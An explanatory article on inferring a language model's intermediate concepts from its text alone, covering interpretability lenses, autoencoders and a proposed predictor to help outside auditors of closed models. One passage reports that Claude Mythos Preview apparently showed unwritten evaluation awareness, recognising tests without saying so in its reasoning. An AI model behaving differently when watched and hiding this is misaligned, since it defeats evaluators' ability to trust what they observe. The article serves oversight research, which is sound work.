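# Predicting a Language Model's Intermediate Concepts from Its Inputs and Outputs Alone

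## What does it mean to predict a model's intermediate concepts from its text alone?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Between receiving a question and answering it, the model computes many internal quantities, and researchers have built tools that translate some of these into words. An intermediate concept is one the model uses to reach its answer, and it does not have to appear in the question or the answer. Predicting intermediate concepts from text alone means guessing what such a tool would report about a model, given only the model's input and output.

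When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model answers "eight". Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the natural way to get from one to the other is to identify the animal as a spider first. The task is to infer "spider" from the question and answer alone.

### Inside a language model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "webs" can take in information from "animal" a few words earlier. The MLP works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives.

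The running total at each position is the residual stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study at Meta of what open models can reveal about closed ones, write it as a sum:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself, $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $k$, and $h^{(l)}$ is the state after layer $l$. The residual stream starts with little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. If the model computes "spider" at all, it does so between these two points.

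A model's activations are the numbers it computes during one run. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every question. Anyone with the weights can run the model on any question and record its activations.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They read its middle layers with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say. The list included "spider", and replacing it with "ant" inside the model changed the top answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, applies the same lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that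 spins webs has". "Spiders" led the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34, but by layer 25 the list had shifted to anatomical words such as "legs" and "claws". This is one prompt on one model, but it shows that an intermediate concept may appear in only a few layers, so what a tool reports depends on which layer it reads.

A readout is the set of concepts that a tool reports from a model's activations, as a list of words or a short text.

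### White-box and black-box access

Whether someone can take a readout depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations, while black-box access is limited to the text the model returns for a given input and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens.

The terms come from security and software testing. Most later work on AI audits cites the version in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which adds a grey-box category for partial views of a model's internals and places token probabilities there. Chlenski and colleagues instead count token probabilities as black-box, since an ordinary programming interface may return them. This wider usage suits the present problem better because probabilities, like words, are part of the model's output, and no one can read "spider" off the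 probability of "eight" as they can off layer 22 with the Jacobian lens.

There is no such disagreement about interpretability tools. Casper and colleagues tabulate the access each audit technique requires, and they list mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, among the techniques that need weights or activations.

### The task

Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the model's answer and $r$ for the readout. Anyone can download an open model, ask it the spider question, and store all three: $x$ is the question, $y$ is "eight", and $r$ is a list with "spider" near the top. Such a record is a white-box trace. A developer of the method would collect many traces on many questions from several source models, the open models that supply the training data, and would then train a separate model, the predictor, to compute a function $f$ such that

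$$f(x, y) \approx r$$

After training, the predictor receives a question and a closed model's answer to it. Given the spider question and the answer "eight", it should output "spider". This output is a guess at a readout that outsiders cannot produce, because only the model's developer can record the necessary activations. The predictor can work from a saved transcript, without any access to the closed model.

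The quantity on the right of that formula is only a readout of the model's intermediate state. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) cautions that finding a concept in an intermediate state does not establish that the model uses it in later computation. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" provides evidence of such use for one question on one model. A predictor has no such evidence about the closed model, and its predictions will be at best as accurate as the tool that labelled its training data.

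The whole procedure, from traces to predictor to a test on an unfamiliar model, is a design that no published study appears to have carried out. Researchers have tested parts of it by building tools that read concepts from models whose internals they can access, and by comparing how far open and closed models agree.

### Three tasks that look similar

Predicting the model's answer ("eight") from the question is a different problem. Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model's answers predict another's, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they took the log-odds, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. They then computed $r^2$ between pairs of models, the share of variation in one model's log-odds that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts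 for. The median across pairs was 0.718. A concept predictor doesn't need this ability because it is given the answer. Matching answers also doesn't show that two models used the same intermediate concepts, since a model that had memorised a link between "webs", "legs" and "eight" would give the same answer as one that passed through "spider".

Attribution, which explains which input words mattered, is closer to predicting intermediate concepts and more easily confused with it. A common method deletes part of the input and measures how much the log-odds change. Deleting "webs" from the spider question would presumably lower the probability of "eight", so an attribution method would return "webs". It could never return "spider", because attribution only picks out pieces of the input and "spider" is not in the input.

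Chlenski and colleagues ran this deletion test on the same models and found that pairs agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answer, with a median $r^2$ of 0.451 for sentence deletions. When they deleted single words, the median fell to 0.168. They conclude that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why. Their own checks show that the overall gap is somewhat overstated, because much of the agreement on answers is agreement about which questions deserve a yes. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions; among questions whose correct answer is no, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Within these groups, models agree on reasons about as well as they agree on confidence, and both levels of agreement are mediocre. Two models that both answer "eight" to the spider question may therefore rely on different words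 to get there, so one model's route is weak evidence of another's.

The last related task is reading a written chain of thought, the working that some models write out before they answer. If a model writes that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, anyone can read the concept "spider" in the text. When the interface returns this working, it is part of the output, and a predictor can use it like any other text. Prediction is harder when the model writes only "eight", or when its working leaves out something its activations contain.

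Such omissions also occur in safety testing. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, gives an example involving evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in each. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that read the model's activations put the rate of unwritten evaluation awareness at 6.5%. The tools may be wrong, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, has a stake in the conclusion because it is asking for more access. Still, the tools would have to be wrong by a large margin to explain an eightfold difference.

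### Why anyone would want this

A company can inspect its own model's internals, so the people who need to predict a model's concepts from its text are outside auditors, safety researchers, and customers deciding whether to rely on it. Chlenski and colleagues observe that the models in most urgent need of interpretability are the ones least open to it. Most users reach the strongest models through an interface that returns text and, at best, log-probabilities for a handful of likely tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave both out of their comparison.

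Anthropic's researchers could see "spider" appear in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, but a member of the public who types the same question sees only the answer, "8".

Official evaluators get more access than the public, but often not much more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often let outside evaluators only query the model and examine its outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Evaluators can also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Regulation may not change this soon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose an interpretation in which black-box access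 with minimal information already corresponds to the code's "best practice" standard.

Developers refuse to expose their models' internal computations mainly to protect trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an impasse between developers and the evaluators who need those computations. It proposes secure hardware that would pass analytical signals to evaluators without revealing the model's parameters.

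Most outsiders currently have little more than a transcript, but there is now a narrow exception. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the arrangement covers six METR employees and excludes model architecture, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. If arrangements like METR's became normal, or if the secure hardware worked at scale, much of the case for a text-only predictor would go away, since an evaluator who can take a readout has no reason to estimate one.

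### Two doubts

The spider question illustrates the task but is a poor test of a predictor, because anyone who reads "the animal that spins webs" will say "spider", even if they have never heard of language models. A predictor that outputs "spider" may have learned something about how models work or only what the question is about, and we can't tell which from the correct answer alone.

Anthropic's swap experiment is a harder case. The question still mentioned webs, but the concept inside the model was "ant" and the answer was 6. A predictor that followed only the topic would wrongly output "spider", while one that also used the answer might infer an animal with six legs. But another model could have "spider" in its middle layers, recall the wrong number of legs and also answer 6. "Spider" would be the correct prediction for that model, even though its transcript is identical to the first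 model's.

The other doubt is whether predictions about closed models can be checked. Anyone can compare the predictor's guess with a real readout on an open model, but closed models, which motivate the method, provide no readout. Chlenski and colleagues had the same problem. Their measures of agreement on answers and deletions could extend to GPT and Gemini models, because these measures require only log-probabilities, but they could not compute any measure that compares two models' internals for closed models.

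The obvious substitute is to treat an open model as closed, by keeping its traces out of training, having the predictor guess from its text, and then checking the guesses against its internals. This test shows how well the predictor works on one unfamiliar model. Extending the result to a closed model assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, and models vary a great deal in how closely they resemble each other. Among the pairs that Chlenski and colleagues compared on BoolQ, agreement on answers alone ranged from an $r^2$ of 0.097 to 0.956. The smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model in the set, including the larger Qwen models.

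## Where do the training labels come from, and how reliable are they?

If an interpretability tool gives the label "insect" when the source models are actually using "spider", the predictor will learn to output "insect", and a test against more labels from the same tool will score that output as correct.

Two kinds of tool can currently supply labels. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the activation. Lenses need much less compute, and researchers have tested them more directly on intermediate concepts.

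### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model scores every token at its final step using a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this matrix to the activations of a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a formula that covers the logit lens and most of its successors. In slightly simplified notation it is

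$$Q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\eta(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one token position. The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate it into the form the last layer uses. The function $\eta$ is the model's own final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result, $Q_\ell$, assigns a probability to every token, and the most probable few tokens are the readout. In the logit lens, $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, which leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged.

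This works near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little to the running total. In earlier layers, the model may store the same concept in a different direction, and then applying $W_U$ gives nonsense. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran the spider experiment, compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They number layers as percentages of the model's depth. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate "Mars", the logit lens found "Mars" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

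The tuned lens learns a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer. Training adjusts them until the lens's distribution $Q_\ell$ comes as close as possible to $P$, the model's actual distribution over the next token. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_\ell) = \sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q_\ell(v)}$$

The sum is over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and equals zero only when the two distributions match. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the target is the model's own final prediction.

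Training on that target can make the lens skip intermediate concepts. Suppose a middle layer holds "Mars" and a request for a colour, and the remaining layers reliably turn these into "red". The lens gets the lowest divergence by mapping the combination straight to "red", so it learns to do the remaining layers' work in one step. Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead. On the Mars prompt, their tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

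A label that repeats the model's answer is worse than a random error for a text-only predictor, because the predictor already receives the answer as input. It can score well by copying "red" from its input, without learning to predict the intermediate concept, Mars.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It keeps the formula above but gets its matrix from derivatives instead of from training on the final prediction. For each layer they compute

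$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. The vector $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $t'$, which is the same or later because attention in these models carries information only forwards. The fraction is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ in $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes as number $j$ in $h_{\ell,t}$ changes. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting positions, all later positions and a large set of prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, with as many rows and columns as the residual stream has numbers.

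The readout is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the same final normalisation as $\eta$. In the general formula, $A_\ell$ has become $J_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ is zero. The top words are those that the activation, on average across contexts, disposes the model to say now or later.

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept and the concept's particular use in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels out the prompt-specific part.

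The computation takes one backward pass through the model for every number in the residual stream, repeated for each prompt. Anthropic's default uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data, though the lens beat both older lenses with only 10 sequences. For Sonnet 4.5, the default stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses nearly the same method with 1,000 sequences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and leaves out the first 16 positions of each sequence.

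Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for why derivatives should avoid the tuned lens's mistake in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. A trained map like the tuned lens estimates what the last layer will contain, given that the current layer contains "basketball", so its estimate includes everything the layers in between usually derive from basketball. A Jacobian measures what would change if the activation contained slightly more "basketball", and a change that small doesn't set off the nonlinear processing that produces the derived content.

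Nanda's contrast needs some qualification. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout through an identity related to Stein's lemma. If activations were Gaussian, the lemma would make the average derivative equal the slope of the best linear fit, so the Jacobian lens would be a regression too. Its advantage must therefore come from real activations not being Gaussian or from its different target. The target matters a good deal, because the tuned lens aims only at the next token while the Jacobian lens covers all later ones. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly.

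His example is the phrase "Michael Jordan". At the token "Jordan", the model has retrieved "basketball" before the text shows whether anyone will ask about sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens that includes later words is more likely to find it.

### Evidence that the lens finds real steps

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts were known in advance and appeared in neither the input nor the expected output. They then checked whether each lens ranked the concept among its top words at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions like the spider one and larger on foreign-language prompts, order of arithmetic operations, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets.

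This test checks only whether the right word is somewhere in the list. The label is the whole list, and the test doesn't penalize any wrong words in it.

The causal experiments answer a different objection, that a word might appear in a readout without doing anything. The spider-to-ant swap is one of them. Each token $s$ has a lens vector $v_s$, the row of $W_U J_\ell$ that belongs to it, which is a direction in the residual stream. To exchange a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, the researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute how much of each the activation contains:

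$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, solves for the two amounts in $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors doesn't change. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activation. The answer would have stayed at 8 if "spider" had been a by-product that didn't affect it.

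They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time swapping in a random concept of the same type. The answer matching the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector appears to change the intermediate concept, rather than just replacing a bit of "8" contained in the first vector with a bit of "6" contained in the second. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If both swaps had worked through the answer, they would have taken effect at the same depth.

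Another experiment tested whether many computations use the same concept. The prompts included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers made the same France-to-China swap in each, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. A broader test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with sixteen kinds of question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

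About half the trials failed even at double strength. The failures clustered in trials where the original concept was only faintly present in the lens beforehand, which was common for number words and rare for countries. Someone collecting labels could therefore keep only concepts whose vectors are strongly present, which would give fewer labels with better evidence for each.

The lens captures only a small part of an activation, but on two-step questions the model's answer depends on that part. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that imply each intermediate, which gave a vector for it without using the lens. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors can express, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they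 also held the lens part fixed, so that later layers could not rebuild it, the remainder's effect dropped to 6%.

### Where the lens can read

Readouts are informative in only part of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, several statistics change at about the same two places, near layers 38 and 92. Between these layers, which span a little over half of the model's depth, the top word tends to persist from one token to the next, as expected of a concept rather than a passing word fragment. Below layer 38 the readouts are mostly noise, and above layer 92 they give the word the model is about to write. By relative depth, the Gemma 3 4B readout of "spiders" falls well inside the informative range.

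These statistics come from the lens, so the lower boundary could be an artifact of the lens. One experiment tested this without the lens by replacing a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about layer 38 it jumped to match one country or the other. Something does change in the model at that depth, although this doesn't prove that earlier layers hold no concepts.

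Results from the R-lens suggest that early layers do hold some intermediate concepts. The R-lens uses the same readout formula as the Jacobian lens but computes the derivatives differently. Errors build up as a derivative passes backwards through many layers, so the R-lens treats some factors as constants, including the denominator in each normalisation step, without changing the model's forward computation. In its developers' own tests, the R-lens found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2 of a model where the Jacobian lens first found it in layer 14. At the word "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens left "Italy" outside its top 1,000. The improvement grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of files on Hugging Face, provides matched versions of the two lenses for several open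 models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 3 27B.

The same trace gets a different label depending on the lens, so anyone building a dataset has to choose which lens to use. A predictor trained on labels from both would learn differences between the lenses as well as differences between the models.

A more basic limit is that a lens can only show concepts that have a single token. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader must combine. Nanda expects trouble with numbers too, since many models write each digit as a separate token and have no single token for twenty-two. The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other, for example when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear. At some positions the top words make no sense to a human reader,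 and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

### Does it hold on open models?

Most of the causal evidence comes from Claude models, but the training labels would come from open models, so replications on open models matter more here than the original results.

Nanda and two junior colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used 25 prompts to build a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Readouts and interventions both worked for foreign-language prompts, and the misspelling test replicated. The researchers also count the test on passages that evoke an unnamed concept as a success, despite low scores, because their dataset accepted only one correct word. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda says the cause could be their own errors or a weaker model.

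The most awkward result came from the two-step factual questions, where swapping the intermediate changed the answers but swapping the answer itself always worked better. This is what we would expect if the lens vector for "France" were partly a vector for "Paris". Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could manage were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that are related in a simple linear way. He may well be right, but the causal evidence for labels like "spider" then comes mainly from closed models. A developer would need to repeat the timing test on each source model before trusting its labels for such questions.

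Small models may be a poor source of labels. *J-Space* found "spiders" in Gemma 3 4B, but *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that, on one measure, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and would struggle with many two-step questions whichever lens was used. The interactive *Jacobian lens* page on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, shows "spiders" as the top entry for the spider question on a more recent open Qwen model.

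Fitting a lens takes little compute, even for a large model. Nanda's team fitted one to an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end processors. They did not check the result closely.

Overall, Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He recommends it for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but is much less confident that it can confirm them. An auditor can still use the lens, because she can check each suggestion by other means. When the lens supplies training labels, though, its false positives become wrong labels unless someone filters them out.

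### Labels in sentences

A natural language autoencoder avoids the single-token limit by describing an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers train them together to minimise

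$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(h)}\Big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is an activation from one chosen layer, $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor $AR$ builds from that text. The loss is the squared distance between $h$ and $AR(z)$, averaged over many activations and texts. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The autoencoders in the study recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

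The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable mainly because the researchers trained both parts, in a warm-up stage, on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the activations came from. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer's output departs from ordinary language. Checks for hidden codes found little evidence of them, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction.

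The descriptions can capture a model's plans. Given the first line of a couplet that ends "grab it", the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced a description that mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. About half the time, the model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

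The main known failure is confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text included the false claim that the passage mentioned a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, so more of the same training is unlikely to remove them. These results are a reason to build labels from recurring themes and discard names, quotations and numbers.

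Theme-level labels can reflect the topic of a text rather than what the model believes. When the researchers used the autoencoder to detect evaluation awareness, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The verbalizer begins its training by summarising the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all their tests of whether the descriptions are informative. This is a particular problem for a text-only predictor, because labels that mostly summarise the input are easy to predict from the input. High accuracy on such labels would be little evidence that the predictor had inferred anything that happened inside the model.

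The training objective may also fail to favour intermediate concepts. In Sonnet 4.5, the content that the Jacobian lens finds never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in an activation, so an autoencoder could omit all of it and still reach the reported reconstruction scores. The rabbit example shows that the autoencoder doesn't always omit this content, but no one appears to have measured how often it does.

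### What a label records

A label records what one tool produced from one model's activations under particular settings. Two of Anthropic's experiments show opposite ways in which the tool's readout can fail to match the concept the model is using.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts about equally often whatever the task. When the researchers swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The same swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and the model kept writing fluent Spanish. A white-box trace of that continuation would carry the label "Spanish", even though the model was not relying on the representation that the lens had read.

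The other experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are in each line to break it in the right place. When the model continued the text, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and altering the lens's number vectors did not move the line breaks. When asked for the count, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. The model had the count and used it both times, but only the second trace would have a label for it. A predictor that inferred a count from the regular line breaks in the first trace would be right, but training would treat its guess as an error.

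## How is a predictor trained to go from input and output to intermediate concepts?

Since the Jacobian lens came out in July 2026, researchers and hobbyists have released dozens of fitted lenses and some collections of readouts, but apparently no complete text-only predictor. The nearest published work either needs the new model's activations or predicts something other than concepts. The steps below are therefore a proposed design, and the evidence for each step comes from other methods that use it.

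### Source models and prompts

A developer first decides which open models to record. These need not be small, since Neuronpedia offers Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, and *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* provides one for Inkling, an open model with about 950 billion parameters. A lens has to be fitted only once for each model, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Inkling's residual stream has 6,144 dimensions, and fitting its lens in batches of 64 dimensions took 96 backward passes for each of 250 prompts, or 24,000 in all.

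A lens is valid only for the exact version of a model it was made for. Developers often release a base version, which only continues text, and a version trained further to hold conversations. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demo, hides its Gemma 4 lenses because they were made for the base versions and would be invalid for the conversational ones. A lens used on the wrong version would still produce lists of words, with no sign that anything was wrong. Conversational versions are better sources because the closed models of interest are conversational, and the further training changes which concepts a lens shows.

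A text-only predictor needs varied training prompts. If every training question resembled the spider question, the predictor would learn to name whatever the question describes, which is no help with a concept such as evaluation awareness. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) faced a similar problem in *LatentQA*, where they trained a language model to answer questions about activations. They noticed that most prompts, such as a question about the colour of the sky, bring out no distinctive behaviour, so they put an instruction in front of each prompt, such as an order to talk like a pirate.

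In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested how the variety of training data affects a model that reads activations. Of two training sets with 400,000 examples each, the more varied one gave better results on most of their tests. A set of one million examples gave better results still.

The source model must also generate the recorded answer itself. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, write the replies in their dataset because the smaller Llama model did not follow the instructions reliably. The activations therefore came from Llama processing text that o1 had written. This was acceptable for their purpose, but it would not work for a white-box trace, where the readout has to describe the computation that produced the answer.

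### Recording a run

For each prompt, the developer stores the text, the exact versions of the model and lens, and the lens's top words at every layer and token position. Storing the activations as well would let someone apply a better lens later, but they take up far more space. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so at two bytes per number its activations take about 0.66 megabytes per token, or about 33 terabytes for 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens. The top 20 words per layer take a few kilobytes per token. Keeping full activations for a small sample is a sensible compromise, because it is enough to check how much the labels would change under another lens.

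Errors at this stage can go unnoticed. A program can capture the residual stream as it enters or leaves a layer, and the reference code for the Jacobian lens captures it as it leaves. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports that capturing it as it enters gives the lens for the neighbouring layer. That lens produced plausible output and had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction. The developer found the error only by comparing the lens with a published one.

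### From thousands of words to one list

The spider prompt from Anthropic's experiment is about eleven tokens long. Ten words per position and layer in a 64-layer model makes about 7,000 entries, which the developer has to reduce to perhaps five concepts. A simple rule counts how often each concept $c$ reaches the top ten:

$$S(c) = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_{\ell,t}(c) \le 10\big]$$

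The index $t$ runs over token positions, $\ell$ runs over the band of layers $B$ where the lens is informative, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The concepts with the highest $S(c)$ form the label. The band has to be measured for each source model, since the range from 38% to 92% of depth comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Counting the layers in which a concept appears favours concepts that persist, and the most persistent one is often just the topic. In Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" led the list in only three of 34 layers, so a concept that stays on the list in every layer could easily outscore it. Scoring each concept by its best rank in any layer would keep brief concepts like "spiders", but it would also include words that reached the top once by accident. Requiring a concept to appear in two or three adjacent layers is a compromise. No one seems to have tested which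 rule gives the best labels.

The choice of token positions matters too. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studied models that handle both text and images. In one model, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens found the name of the object behind an answer for most questions when applied at the best later token, which was usually one of the markers that structure a chat. A developer who discarded those markers as formatting would lose the concept. But the researchers could pick the best token because they already knew the object, and someone labelling ordinary conversations would not know it.

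The list also needs a filter for generic words. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes a version of the Jacobian lens, reduced to its strongest values, that beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers but produced only nine different top words across all the prompts, all generic. The developer can remove words that appear in the readouts of a large share of unrelated traces. But if half the prompts are about animals, this filter will also remove "animal".

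### Dropping words that the text already contains

To keep the predictor from scoring well by copying words from the question or the answer, the developer removes those words from the list. Suppose the reduced list for the spider question is "legs", "spider", "eight", "web", "arachnid", "insect", "crawl" and "count". "Legs" and "web" appear in the question and "eight" appears in the answer, so only "spider", "arachnid", "insect", "crawl" and "count" remain.

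This step will remove many of the words in a readout. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* analyses the Jacobian lens as a forecast of the model's coming output and finds that most of the forecast concerns the near future, so many words in a readout will be ones the model writes a moment later. Noise words are less likely to appear in the text, so they make up a larger share of the readout afterwards.

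The filter can also delete a real intermediate concept. If a prompt contains the word "test" and the model concludes that it is being tested, the filter removes "test" from the label. When a model writes out its reasoning, it may mention nearly every concept it uses, so the filter leaves an empty list. The developer should keep such traces, because a predictor that never sees an empty list will learn to name a hidden concept every time.

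Matching has to cover different forms of a word, so that "web" is removed when the question contains "webs". But a simple search for matching letters would also remove "ant" whenever the text contains "want".

### One vocabulary for many models

Model families divide text into tokens differently. One model may have a single token for "spider" while another splits the word in two, so an ordinary lens on the second model can never list "spider". Without correction, the predictor would learn that such models never represent the concept of a spider.

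*The Elephant in the Question* handles this by checking whether the first token of any spelling of each name is in the top ten. The rule fails when two names begin with the same token, so the researchers had to leave out one pair of objects. It would also credit "spider" for any other word that starts with the same token.

A fixed list of concepts avoids the problem by scoring the same words in every model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens with 13,731 rows, each scoring one word or phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the Jacobian lens to concepts that take more than one token. With a fixed list, the predictor can learn only the concepts on it.

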